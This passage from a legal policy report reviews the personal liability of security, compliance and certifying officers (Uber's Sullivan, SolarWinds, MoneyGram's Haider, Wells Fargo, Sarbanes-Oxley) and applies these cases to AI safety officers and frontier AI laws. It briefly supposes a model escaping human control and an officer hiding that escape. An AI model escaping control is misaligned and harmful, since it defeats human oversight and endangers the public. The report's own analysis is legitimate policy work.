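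Sullivan faced up to eight years in prison, and prosecutors asked for 15 months. In May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years of probation, a $50,000 fine and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, 200 hours of community service. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) quotes Orrick's warning that the next such defendant would go to prison, "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis". He also said that anyone who thought the case was about "judgment calls" had not understood it.

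Sullivan appealed on several grounds, including that the judge should have told the jurors to look for a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. During the appeal, the Department of Justice changed its position and agreed that the crime requires such a link, but argued that the instructions had conveyed this. The three appeals judges unanimously agreed that they had, since there was only one proceeding and Sullivan knew all about it.

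The trial judge had told jurors that withholding information could count as obstruction if the person had an improper purpose. Sullivan objected that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. McKeown did not decide whether an employee without such a duty can commit this crime merely by staying silent. She reasoned that Uber had conceded its own duty to disclose, and that any jury that found Sullivan withheld the information to influence the FTC must also have found that he wilfully caused Uber to break that duty. An officer can therefore be guilty of obstruction for causing the company to break its duty, even if the law places no such duty on the officer.

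Sullivan argued against the misprision charge that the non-disclosure agreement had in effect authorised the hackers' access. The judges replied that a company cannot make a crime lawful by approving it afterwards. Sullivan had also prosecuted hackers himself, which made it hard for him to claim that he had not recognised a felony.

The appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for June 29. That refusal leaves the convictions in place without endorsing the appeals court's reasoning.

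These two crimes would cover only some concealment by an AI safety officer. The obstruction law that prosecutors used against Sullivan applies to proceedings before federal agencies and to congressional inquiries. If an officer lied to California officials about a safety incident, prosecutors would have to use state law instead. Misprision requires a federal felony and some active step to hide it. An officer who paid off thieves and disguised their theft of model weights could be guilty. If a model escaped human control with no human criminal involved, hiding the escape would probably not be misprision, even though the escape could be far more dangerous than a theft.

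### Failure and deception

In both cases, the courts largely did not judge the quality of the security work. The hackers who breached Uber in 2016 used nearly the same method as the hacker in 2014, and Sullivan had by then been at the company for more than a year. A British regulator would have asked what he had done in that time to remove login keys from the company's code. Carlos Abarca of TSB had to answer a similar question about a supplier's letter, and he paid a fine although no one accused him of lying. American prosecutors had no comparable rule to use against Sullivan, and the SEC failed when it tried to use accounting law for that purpose in the SolarWinds case.

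The FTC has come closer to punishing failure. In 2022 it brought a case over a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, against both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. Among other things, the FTC criticised Rellas for hiring senior executives for areas such as finance and marketing but none for security. It also accused Drizly of misleading customers. The FTC did not fine Rellas, but if he runs another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, the resulting order requires him to set up a security programme there. The case shows that a regulator can hold an individual to better practice without sending anyone to prison, and that this individual can be the executive who failed to hire a security chief.

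There are good reasons to treat deception more severely than failure. Even a competent security team can lose to a foreign intelligence service, and it is hard for a jury to judge afterwards whether spending another million dollars would have stopped the attack. It is much easier to judge whether someone told an investigator that files were encrypted while knowing they were not.

Lies also keep customers from protecting themselves and regulators from warning other companies. Sullivan faced no obvious personal penalty for the 2016 breach, but he had a motive to hide it because it made his recent testimony look bad. A law that also fined officers for safety failures would give them more reason to hide those failures. Legislators who want such fines should make the penalty for concealment much heavier than the penalty for the original failure. They could also require that someone other than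 the safety officer decide whether to report an incident. At Uber, Sullivan was also a deputy general counsel, and he took the lead in handling the breach even though his own testimony was at stake.

The distinction is less clear in fraud cases. The SEC had to prove that SolarWinds' security was worse than its website suggested, so it used the security failures as evidence of deception. A company with poor security and a vague website could have been safer from this claim than one with average security and a detailed website. That gives some support to critics who expect personal liability to lead to vaguer promises. California limits how vague large AI developers can be by requiring them to describe their thresholds, safeguards and testing, but they can still choose how precisely to do so.

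Prosecutors have continued to look for deception. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor. It accused her of misleading federal agencies about whether a cloud product met their security requirements and of obstructing audits. Hillmer managed the product and was not the contractor's security chief, but the same accusation would fit a safety officer who told an outside auditor that missing controls were in place.

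### Candid warnings as evidence

To get money for repairs, security chiefs have to tell management in writing how bad things are. In the SolarWinds case, the SEC quoted slides containing such warnings to show that Brown knew the public page was misleading, which worried other security chiefs. If a warning can later become proof of guilty knowledge, a cautious officer may tone it down, deliver it by phone or send it through a lawyer in the hope of keeping it confidential. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe the fear that the case would discourage security teams from looking for weaknesses at all. Such habits would badly harm an AI developer, because its executives can't judge a release without blunt reports from the people who test the model.

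Engelmayer's ruling supports part of this objection. He accepted the internal warnings as evidence of what Brown knew, and securities law does not protect a memo because its author was trying to help. But the SEC also used much of the same material to challenge the podcasts, the risk disclosures and the accounting controls, and it lost on all of them. The internal warnings helped the SEC only where they contradicted a specific public claim by the company.

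Under that theory, Brown could safely have kept writing alarming slides if SolarWinds had corrected the page. The practical remedy for an AI developer is to regularly compare its published framework with its testers' findings and correct any sentence that is no longer true. Sending the findings to a lawyer would not correct a false sentence, and investigators can still ask witnesses about the underlying facts.

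The objection is also slightly wrong about who is at risk. The SEC did not sue the engineer who had criticised the remote access system. His warning created a legal risk for Brown, who had received it and also vouched for the company's security in public. Employees who only report problems have little to fear from this kind of fraud claim. The greater danger is that an officer in Brown's position will discourage them from putting problems in writing, and the company will lose their warnings.

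The fault standard is part of the problem. When liability depends on scienter, an officer's knowledge can be used against them, so one who avoids bad news may be harder to catch. Courts can treat a refusal to look at obvious danger signs as recklessness, but that is difficult to prove. Ignorance is a weaker defence under a negligence standard, because a regulator can ask why the officer did not find out. A British-style rule might therefore do less harm to internal candour than American fraud law, even though it would put more officers at risk.

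The later history of the case supports the objectors more than the ruling does. Someone presenting a request for money naturally focuses on the worst systems, and an outsider may think the presentation describes the whole company. About eighteen months after suing, the SEC conceded that SolarWinds had followed several of the practices on its website. Brown spent about two years publicly accused of fraud before the agency dropped the case, and because no court decided the question, he was never formally cleared. An officer who saw this happen may reasonably write less down, regardless of Engelmayer's ruling.

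A legislature could respond by barring regulators from using an internal warning to prove its author's knowledge if the author had promptly sent it to the people able to correct the public statement. This narrow protection would cover an officer who raised the alarm and was ignored. It would not help Sullivan because, according to the Department of Justice, his reaction to the breach was "we can't let this get out", and he kept the facts from the lawyer best placed to insist on disclosure.

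### Statements that would put an AI safety officer at risk

AI developers' safety frameworks are much like the SolarWinds page. They appear on company websites, where customers and policymakers are the main readers but investors can see them too. A court could treat a framework as information that matters to investors even if it doesn't mention the developer's share price.

If a company promises "We will have outsiders test each model", a later failure does not prove that it was lying when it made the promise. A present-tense claim such as "Outsiders test each of our models before release" becomes false when the company skips a test. An officer who knows about the skipped test and keeps sending customers the link to that claim is in much the same position as Brown. Companies rarely reread old web pages, so the officer would be wise to assign someone to check them after each release.

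| What the AI safety officer does | Closest event in the two cases | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Says on a podcast that the company takes catastrophic risk very seriously | Brown's general remarks about security | Puffery, so no fraud claim |
| Approves a warning to investors that thieves might steal the model weights, without listing each weak point | SolarWinds' risk warnings | Adequate, unless the officer knows that a theft has already happened |
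| Files an early incident report that is incomplete but matches what staff know so far | SolarWinds' first report of the attack | Probably no violation |
| Tells customers that only a few employees can copy the weights, after reading a memo that hundreds can | Brown and the Security Statement | A fraud claim could proceed |
| Tells a federal investigator that nobody has taken the weights, knowing that someone has | Sullivan and the FTC | Obstruction |
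| Pays the thieves and has them sign a contract that calls them testers | Sullivan and the non-disclosure agreement | Misprision, and obstruction if a federal investigation is pending |

An officer in Brown's position can also end up closer to Sullivan's without making any new statement. Suppose the officer truthfully tells the FTC in March that no one outside the company has ever had the weights, and a thief copies them in April while the inquiry is still open. McKeown left open whether silence alone would be a crime for someone with no personal duty to speak. But if the company has a duty to update the FTC and the officer deliberately keeps it from doing so, prosecutors have a clear route to a conviction under her opinion.

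## When compliance and risk officers are punished for the firm's failures

The courts largely avoided judging how well Timothy Brown and Joseph Sullivan protected their companies, but federal financial regulators have judged the work of compliance, risk and audit officers, whose job is to catch other people's wrongdoing. The Treasury Department penalised Thomas Haider of the money transfer company MoneyGram for leaving suspicious outlets open, and he eventually paid $250,000. A bank regulator ordered three former Wells Fargo executives to pay a total of $18.5 million, partly for failing to raise the alarm about fake accounts. Two of them eventually paid $150,000 between them, and the third paid nothing.

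### Haider and the 49 outlets

MoneyGram's customers send cash through independently owned outlets, such as convenience stores. In the 2000s telephone fraudsters persuaded people to send them money this way, and some outlet owners took part in the schemes. The Bank Secrecy Act requires companies like MoneyGram to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme and to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury.

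Haider was chief compliance officer from 2003 to May 2008. He oversaw the Fraud Department, which collected customer complaints, and the department that filed suspicious activity reports. In 2006 and 2007, fraud staff proposed a policy for disciplining or dropping high-risk outlets. Haider had a draft by March 2007 and had the authority to adopt it, but the Sales Department objected and he never adopted it. His later admissions appear in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

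That April the director of fraud recommended closing a number of Canadian outlets and gave Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, which accounted for about 58% of the reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. James Ugoh owned or ran four of the 49, and those four had drawn 150 fraud reports and more than $300,000 in losses. Ugoh later pleaded guilty to fraud offences and admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud. Haider had "ultimate authority" to close outlets, but he left the vast majority of the 49 open after Sales objected.

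Haider could have fixed another problem without fighting Sales. The Fraud Department counted complaints against each outlet, but he had set up the programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports did not generally see the counts. An AI developer could make the same mistake if one team logged attempts to misuse a model but the people who report incidents to the state never saw the log.

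### Can a company's duty fall on its officer?

MoneyGram settled first, in 2012, admitting that it had wilfully failed to run an effective programme and forfeiting $100 million. In December 2014 the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider personally. Prosecutors sued to collect it and to bar him from the financial industry for some years. Their complaint, summarised in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Sues Thomas E. Haider*, alleged that he had known since 2004 that Toronto police considered one outlet "dirty".

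Haider had a respectable legal defence. The act requires "each financial institution" to establish a programme, whereas a neighbouring provision on suspicious transactions also mentions directors, officers and employees. He argued that Congress had therefore deliberately left individuals out of the programme duty.

Judge David Doty rejected this argument in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016). He relied on the act's general penalty clause, which covers any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully violates the act. The clause lists two exceptions, and the programme duty is not one of them. Doty only refused to dismiss the case, so he did not decide whether Haider had done anything wrong. His ruling also does not bind other judges.

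Under Doty's reasoning, a legislature can place every duty on the developer and still expose its officers to penalties by adding a few words to the penalty clause. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, but an amendment that added "and any officer" would expose safety officers too. The word "wilfully" would protect them less than it seems to. In civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, FinCEN treats reckless disregard as wilful.

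The case settled in May 2017, nine years after Haider left MoneyGram. He agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transmitters for three years. No court tested the facts, though his admissions make them less doubtful than in most settlements. He had also complained that the government told the media about its investigation and that his next employer fired him as a result. Doty put off deciding that complaint, and the case settled before he returned to it.

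### Wells Fargo's risk officer

Between 2013 and 2016, thousands of Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission or cheated in other ways. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought charges against five former executives in January 2020. Two settled. The other three, Claudia Russ Anderson, David Julian and Paul McLinko, contested the charges at a 38-day hearing before one of the agency's administrative judges.

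Russ Anderson was the retail bank's risk officer. She reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and from late 2013 also to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. In January 2025 the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, found against her in the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). A settlement later set his decision aside and she denies the charges, so his findings are best read as the regulator's view of a risk officer's duties.

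Hsu relied heavily on "credible challenge", a duty in the bank's policies to contest risky plans with an informed alternative view. He found that Russ Anderson knew the sales goals were unreasonable and did not press Tolstedt or Loughlin to change them. Russ Anderson replied that she had no unilateral authority over the goals, that her superiors already knew about the misconduct, and that even Tolstedt would have been ignored or replaced for trying to abolish the goals. Hsu answered that she could still have argued for a change, and that if she could not lower the goals herself, telling the people who could was "her best tool".

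Some of Hsu's evidence that she kept quiet is weak. Loughlin testified that she was slow to bring him problems and that he could not recall hearing about an important monitoring system. Hsu inferred that she had never told him about it. But Loughlin paid $1.25 million to settle his own case, which gave him an interest in appearing uninformed, and he may have forgotten what she told him.

The documents are more damaging. When examiners asked in 2015 how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct, Russ Anderson mentioned 30 and later another 160. Hsu found that she knew the true figure was about 1,000 or more a year. She also kept criticism of the bank's existing sales practices out of a 2014 presentation to a risk committee because "this deck is subject to the regulators review". She testified that she had worried the information was poorly vetted and might later "have a blowback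 at me".

Critics of personal liability predict this sort of caution. The presentation was for colleagues who needed to know what was going wrong, but Hsu found that she did not tell them aloud either.

### The auditors' defences

Julian, the chief auditor, had advantages that Russ Anderson lacked. He reported directly to the board's audit committee and ran a department of about 1,100 people. In a companion *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Hsu found that Julian's staff had not adequately tested account-opening controls, although the bank ranked sales misconduct among its highest risks. Julian meanwhile told directors that controls were generally effective. In October 2015 his department concluded that the bank needed to manage sales risks better, but according to an examiner, it never shared that conclusion outside the department.

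Julian argued that the board already knew about the problem and that reporting it again would bury more useful information. Hsu replied that the misconduct had gone on for years, so the directors plainly needed to hear about it again. He thought Julian's rule would let anyone escape the duty to report by pointing to somebody else who knew.

McLinko was the audit executive responsible for the retail bank. In November 2013 he received a notice about 177 bankers suspected of moving money to make new accounts look funded. He admitted not reading all of it and not passing it on to Julian. His expert witness testified that many of the relevant duties belonged to Julian above him or to the audit managers below him. Hsu objected that this would leave McLinko responsible for almost nothing. The British parliamentary commission had heard much the same defence from bankers after 2008.

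### How $18.5 million became $150,000

All three executives went to a federal appeals court, and the OCC settled before it could rule.

| Executive | Penalty sought in 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, retail risk officer | $5 million | $10 million and an industry ban | $0, no ban |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
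| Paul McLinko, audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), which Russ Anderson signed that October, requires her to obey banking law and show the order to the head of any bank she joins. She admitted nothing, and the order "shall not be construed as an adjudication on the merits".

The OCC still maintains that all its cases were warranted. Christopher McNeil, the retired administrative judge, suggested in American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* that the agency may have retreated because it expected to lose in the appeals courts, which have grown hostile to in-house tribunals. The Supreme Court restricted the use of these tribunals in *SEC v. Jarkesy* in 2024. Julian also thought he would probably have won on a technicality before any judge considered his conduct. The small settlements are therefore poor evidence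 that the officers did their jobs well, but no independent court has ruled that they did them badly.

The bank's insurance paid the three executives' legal fees, which may have exceeded $100 million by that point. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian said that he would have had no choice but to settle if he had been paying his own legal fees. He also called the increase in his proposed fine, from $2 million to $7 million, retaliation for refusing to settle.

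The OCC acknowledged in 2017 that it had been slow to act on Wells Fargo's sales practices, and Julian believes it blamed him to distract from this. A regulator that had examined an AI developer shortly before a disaster would also have a reputation to protect, and so a motive to blame the safety officer. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to sue officers in ordinary federal court, which would also avoid the *Jarkesy* problem.

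### When the SEC charges a compliance officer

The SEC requires investment advisers to appoint a chief compliance officer. Since 2014, its enforcement directors have said they generally charge one only if the officer took part in misconduct unrelated to compliance, tried to obstruct or mislead the SEC's staff, or showed "a wholesale failure" to carry out the job (McGuireWoods, 2015). Gurbir Grewal, a later director, repeated the list in October 2023.

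The SEC does not seem to publish a count of cases under each heading. *SEC Enforcement Division Director Clarifies Approach to Compliance Officer Liability* (Bandy, DiCanio and colleagues, 2023) reports that Grewal called actions against compliance officers "exceedingly rare". In 2015 Commissioner Luis Aguilar found only a handful of cases over eleven years against people who did only compliance work. Most of the compliance officers charged had also been owners, chief executives or portfolio managers.

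Punishing officers who took part in misconduct is easy to justify, but these cases are of little use in judging safety officers' liability. In June 2023, for example, the SEC charged Steven Teixeira, a payment company's compliance chief, with insider trading. The case for punishing obstruction is nearly as clear, and Sullivan's conviction shows that prosecutors can pursue it without a special rule for compliance staff.

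Wholesale failure is harder to define. In 2015 the compliance chief at the advisory business of BlackRock, an asset manager, paid a $60,000 penalty, largely because the firm had no written procedure for telling fund directors about a portfolio manager's outside business. One missing procedure at a firm that size is hardly a wholesale failure. Commissioner Daniel Gallagher dissented because the SEC's rule requires the adviser, not its compliance officer, to adopt and implement procedures. He feared that officers would learn to avoid taking responsibility for them.

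Grewal later said that the SEC does not second-guess good-faith judgments "made after reasonable inquiry and analysis" (Compliance Week, *SEC's Grewal*, 2023). That would be a sensible standard for AI, where competent testers can disagree about what a result means. But it is only a statement of policy, which the next director can change.

### Attempts to narrow the standard

In 2021 the New York City Bar Association and several industry groups proposed a framework for deciding when a compliance officer's failure is bad enough to charge. The SEC would ask whether the officer made a good-faith effort, whether the failure concerned a central part of the compliance programme, whether it lasted long enough to give the officer several chances to fix it, and whether the SEC had published guidance on the subject. A lack of resources or an unworkable company structure would count in the officer's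 favour.

The SEC never adopted the framework, but Commissioner Hester Peirce used it in 2022 to explain her vote for charging a small adviser's compliance officer. The National Society of Compliance Professionals published a similar set of questions that year. It put more weight on whether the officer had real or only nominal power over the conduct and whether the firm's leaders had supported the officer.

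FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, said in Regulatory Notice 22-10 (March 2022) that a compliance officer is not liable for poor supervision merely because of the title. The firm must have given the officer supervisory responsibility, either expressly or by implication, such as by asking the officer to review certain trades. FINRA then considers whether the officer carried out that responsibility reasonably. It treats an inadequate budget, too many other duties and responsibilities shared in a confusing way as reasons not to bring charges.

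FINRA's approach would suit AI companies better than the SEC's, because safety titles cover such different jobs, from running tests to approving releases.

### Responsibility without authority

The usual argument for punishing gatekeepers is that they are easier to deter than the people who profit. A sales manager may earn a large bonus from a crooked outlet, while the compliance officer gets little from keeping it open, so a moderate personal penalty could be enough to make the officer refuse. FinCEN's acting director, Jamal El-Hindi, said after the Haider settlement that accountability "strengthens the compliance profession" by protecting the reputations of its honest members.

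Compliance officers reply that they are often among the least powerful managers at a firm. They bring in no revenue, they depend on executives they may have to oppose, and they can be blamed for decisions they argued against. An OCC examiner made a similar point in a May 2015 email about Wells Fargo. The examiner wrote that the agency, by concentrating on the audit department, was giving management a "free ride" and trying to "pin the tail" on the wrong donkey.

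Haider's admissions support the gatekeeper argument. His staff had already found the bad outlets, so he did not need a larger budget, and he had the power to close them. Personal liability could plausibly help someone in his position, because he could have told Sales that he would be fined if the outlets stayed open. But it is unknown whether MoneyGram's chief executive would have backed him. Nobody in Sales seems to have been penalized for objecting, so the threat applied only to Haider's side of the dispute.

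The compliance officers' reply is stronger in Russ Anderson's case, because she had to challenge sales goals set by her own boss. Punishing her for the goals would have been unfair, but Hsu mostly faulted her for what she did and did not say. She needed nobody's permission to give examiners an accurate number. Julian would also have had trouble complaining about his position, since he had a large staff and direct access to the board.

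The executives above them were eventually punished too. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, paid $17.5 million and accepted an industry ban. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. The OCC (2025) collected a total of $43,175,000 from eight other executives. If the agency had pursued only the risk and audit staff, the examiner's complaint would be much harder to answer.

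### What an AI safety officer would need

A safety officer should face a penalty for allowing a dangerous release only if they had the power to stop it, as Haider had over outlets. The developer should record that power in writing, and only the board should be able to overrule or dismiss the officer. Anthropic's safety officer now comes closest to having this power. Officers without it should answer only for the quality of their own work and for reporting what they find.

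A duty to report also needs an end point. Hsu's answer to Julian implies that an officer must keep repeating a warning for as long as the problem lasts, which could leave a safety officer liable for the board's inaction. A fairer statute would have the officer send the warning in writing straight to the directors, bypassing the chief executive, and give them a fixed time to respond. If the directors went ahead with the release, they would be responsible for it. The officer would still have to tell the regulator about an imminent danger.

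An officer who asks for more testers or computing power should also be able to put the request on file, and whoever refuses it should share responsibility for tests that the team then cannot run. *SEC Director of Enforcement Likes CCOs and Seldom Prosecutes Them* describes a similar case, in which the SEC in effect charged a chief executive with giving the compliance officer too little support.

The officer would also need the protection for good-faith judgments that Grewal described, written into the statute so that a new enforcement director could not withdraw it. This protection should not cover lying to examiners or deciding to ignore results like those in the spreadsheets on Haider's desk.

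The developer should have to pay the officer's legal costs until a court rules, and be able to recover them if the officer turns out to have lied. Julian could hold out for five years because an insurer was paying. A safety officer at a start-up with little insurance might have to accept a penalty and a ban within months, even with a good defence.

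## Executives who must sign: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer sign fixed statements about every annual and quarterly report. Haider and the Wells Fargo executives could argue for years about what their jobs had required, but the signed statements leave less room for that argument. Congress passed the Act after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Most companies have since built large internal systems to support the two signatures. Prosecutors and the SEC have seldom punished anyone for the signature alone, and researchers disagree about whether the requirement made companies report more honestly.

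### Two certificates

The same two executives sign one certificate under section 302 of the act and another under section 906. In the section 302 text, from the U.S. Code (2010), each of them states that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission;
- to their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances and results;
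- they are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that important information reaches the signers, and recently evaluated them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or others with a significant role in the controls;
- the report discloses any significant changes to the controls since the evaluation.

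The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, extended what executives certify about controls to include non-financial information. It also explained that accounts can follow every accounting rule and still fail to present a company fairly.

The statements about the report's accuracy and fairness are limited to what the signer knows, but the others describe the signer's own actions. An executive who signs without opening the report therefore makes a false statement, even if every figure in the report is correct.

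Section 906, the criminal provision, sets a maximum prison term of ten years for a "knowing" violation and twenty for a "willful" one. The section, codified in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, does not define either word. Both offences require the signer to know that the report does not meet the section's requirements, and "willful", as in the FRONTIER Act, usually also requires knowledge that the act was unlawful. A finance chief who signs to hide a fraud would commit the willful offence, while one who knows that a figure is wrong but sincerely thinks the law allows a correction next quarter might commit only the knowing one.

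The penalties in section 906 apply only to people who certify, despite its heading, "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports". An executive who refuses to sign commits no crime under the section but leaves the company with an incomplete filing. An AI law could give a developer's safety officer the same leverage by barring the developer from releasing a model without the officer's signature.

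Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay a year's bonuses and any profits from selling its shares, whether or not they knew about the misconduct. A federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that they must repay even if the misconduct was someone else's.

### HealthSouth and the cases that followed

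HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital chain, overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Weston Smith, one of its former chief financial officers, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification and received 27 months in prison. Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive, went to trial. Former finance executives testified that he had known about the fraud, but the jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2005.

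The acquittal is weak evidence about section 906 itself. According to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, the certification charge was one of three dozen, and jurors had to complete a 37-page verdict form. Lawyers told the newspaper that if the jury had been convinced Scrushy knew about the fraud, it would probably have convicted him on that charge too.

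Section 906 adds little for the same reason. A certification charge requires proof that the executive knew the accounts were false, and a prosecutor who has that proof can usually charge fraud anyway. Four years later, in a shareholder lawsuit with a lower burden of proof, an Alabama judge found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion. Ten years after the act, Treasury & Risk (2012) cited the Reuters legal writer Allison Frankel's view that certification had not helped prosecutors much.

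The SEC has a broader civil power under section 302. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) read the SEC's rule as covering careless as well as dishonest certification, but they found almost no enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) counts fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone.

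The SEC had never brought a case solely over a careless certification, and it had apparently brought just one solely over a knowingly false certification. It usually added the certification claim to a fraud case, mostly against executives of small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg consider this a deliberate and bad policy. A count of cases cannot show how many careless certifications the agency passed over, but an executive at a large company has little reason to fear punishment for signing one.

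John Stumpf of Wells Fargo is a partial exception. The SEC found that in 2015 and 2016 he signed and certified filings that he "should have known were misleading", which describes negligence. He paid a $2.5 million penalty. The SEC can evidently penalize the head of a very large bank for carelessly certifying filings, although in this case the bank's sales scandal was already notorious.

### The signatures underneath

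No chief executive can check every figure in a large company's accounts, so most companies ask lower-level managers to sign sub-certifications, internal statements that the information from their departments is accurate and complete. The act does not require this, but the practice spread within a year. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reports a survey of 555 finance officials, more than two-thirds of whom already had to certify information they supplied.

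A company can have dozens of sub-certifiers. Morrison (2018) reports in *Benchmarking* that among about 100 companies, the most common number was 11 to 20, and 19% had 50 or more. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) covers a late-2025 survey of 102 companies, in which 92% used sub-certifications and a quarter of respondents had more than 50 people signing.

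Sub-certifications help senior executives. Lynn (2022), in *One More Anniversary*, explains that a prosecutor will find it harder to prove that a chief executive knew a report was wrong if the responsible managers had all signed that it was right. That protects honest executives who were deceived, but a company can also collect the signatures mainly for their value in court. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that with enough sub-certifications "no one knows where" final responsibility lies.

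Much of the EY survey suggests that the process is routine paperwork. About 68% of companies gave everyone the same questionnaire, whether they worked in tax or computer security. Most sent it out after the reporting period had ended and allowed two weeks or less for an answer. Only 3% required regular training for the people who signed. Many respondents said the process had rarely or never identified a concern, and about a third of companies had no formal procedure for examining one.

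A manager who expects to sign may fix an error before reporting it, so a low number of reported concerns does not prove that nobody checked. One respondent said the process could prompt conversations and edits to draft reports even when nobody raised a formal concern. But the survey did not measure how many errors the process prevented, and a single form sent out at the last minute is a poor way to find errors.

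Sub-certification may even discourage people from speaking up. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants responded to a fraud by a superior. When the superior had signed a sub-certification, participants felt less personal responsibility and were less inclined to report the fraud. It made no difference whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its report. The experiment measured stated intentions, and employees facing a real fraud might behave differently, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that more signatures mean more watchfulness.

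The chains seem to spread responsibility more reliably than checking, but they can still be useful after a failure. The SEC (2023) accused Carrie Tolstedt, the head of Wells Fargo's retail bank, of signing sub-certifications when she knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the bank's disclosures were misleading. Her signature connected her to filings that Stumpf had certified. She settled without admitting the allegations, agreeing to a $3 million penalty, about $1.9 million in repayment and interest, and a permanent ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

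Sub-certifications would be more useful to an AI developer if each person certified facts about their own work. The head of biological testing could confirm which version of the model the team tested, when testing finished and whether the report included every result. The safety officer should then have to examine some of the underlying evidence. The British regulator fined Carlos Abarca of TSB for relying on a supplier's reassuring letter without checking the basis for it.

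### What happened to share prices and accounts

The SEC first required certifications shortly before the act. On June 27, 2002, it ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of the largest listed companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 firms with a deadline of August 14. If investors had learned anything new from the certifications, shares of companies that signed should have risen and shares of those that missed the deadline should have fallen. Neither group's shares moved unusually. In an account from Florida State University (2007), Haslem explained, "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad." Griffin and Lont, in *Taking the Oath*, also found no significant reaction.

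Hirtle, in *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs*, found that shares in the 42 bank holding companies under the order rose by 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected on the day of certification. Most of that gain came from banks that certified before the deadline. Chang and colleagues, in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), also found that companies whose leaders certified gained on average.

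Outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans, so an oath might reassure them more about banks than about other companies. Signing early may also have signalled confidence in a way that signing on the deadline did not. The effect of signing on the deadline is hard to measure, because hundreds of companies signed that day and the S&P 500 rose by about 4%. These studies look for share price movements beyond those of the wider market, so they would miss the effect of the certifications if relief about them lifted the whole market.

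Share prices show only whether investors learned something that week. Legislators also care whether executives checked their accounts more carefully in later years. Researchers look for evidence of this in earnings management, the practice of adjusting results to make profits look better. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that after the act, American companies did less of this through accounting estimates but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to hit a profit target. An AI developer could respond similarly to a signature requirement, by reporting its test results accurately but choosing easier tests.

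It is uncertain how much of the decline came from certification. The act also created a new regulator for auditors, strengthened audit committees and made companies assess their internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. Because nearly every listed company had to certify from August 2002, there was no good comparison group.

Vermeer, in *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014), found that companies that certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their income, but honest managers may have been more willing to sign. India provides a more informative comparison, because a 2013 law required certification of annual accounts but not quarterly ones. Before the law, too many annual profit figures had a zero as their second digit and too few had a nine, a sign that managers were rounding profits such as 1.98 billion up to 2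 billion. Afterwards, the pattern largely disappeared from annual profits, while quarterly profits showed no improvement. Certification could explain that difference, though auditors also examine annual accounts more thoroughly.

Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, rose after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and later fell. Treasury & Risk reports that Reuters took this as evidence that the act was working. Companies may have found more old errors at first and then made fewer new ones, but the later fall could also mean that they stopped looking as hard. Likewise, a drop in reported AI safety incidents could mean fewer incidents or less effort to find them.

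The act's costs, like its benefits, are hard to attribute to individual provisions. Cunningham (2025) told a House committee that Sarbanes-Oxley often puts "process over performance". He mainly criticized the outside audit of internal controls, and he wanted officers' certifications to carry more weight than standard audit language. The expense of Sarbanes-Oxley is therefore a weak argument against requiring only an officer's signature.

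### New York's two signers

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the state's frontier AI law, already runs a certification system for cybersecurity. Banks, insurers and other firms it licenses must file a statement by April 15 each year. Since a 2023 amendment, the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign it.

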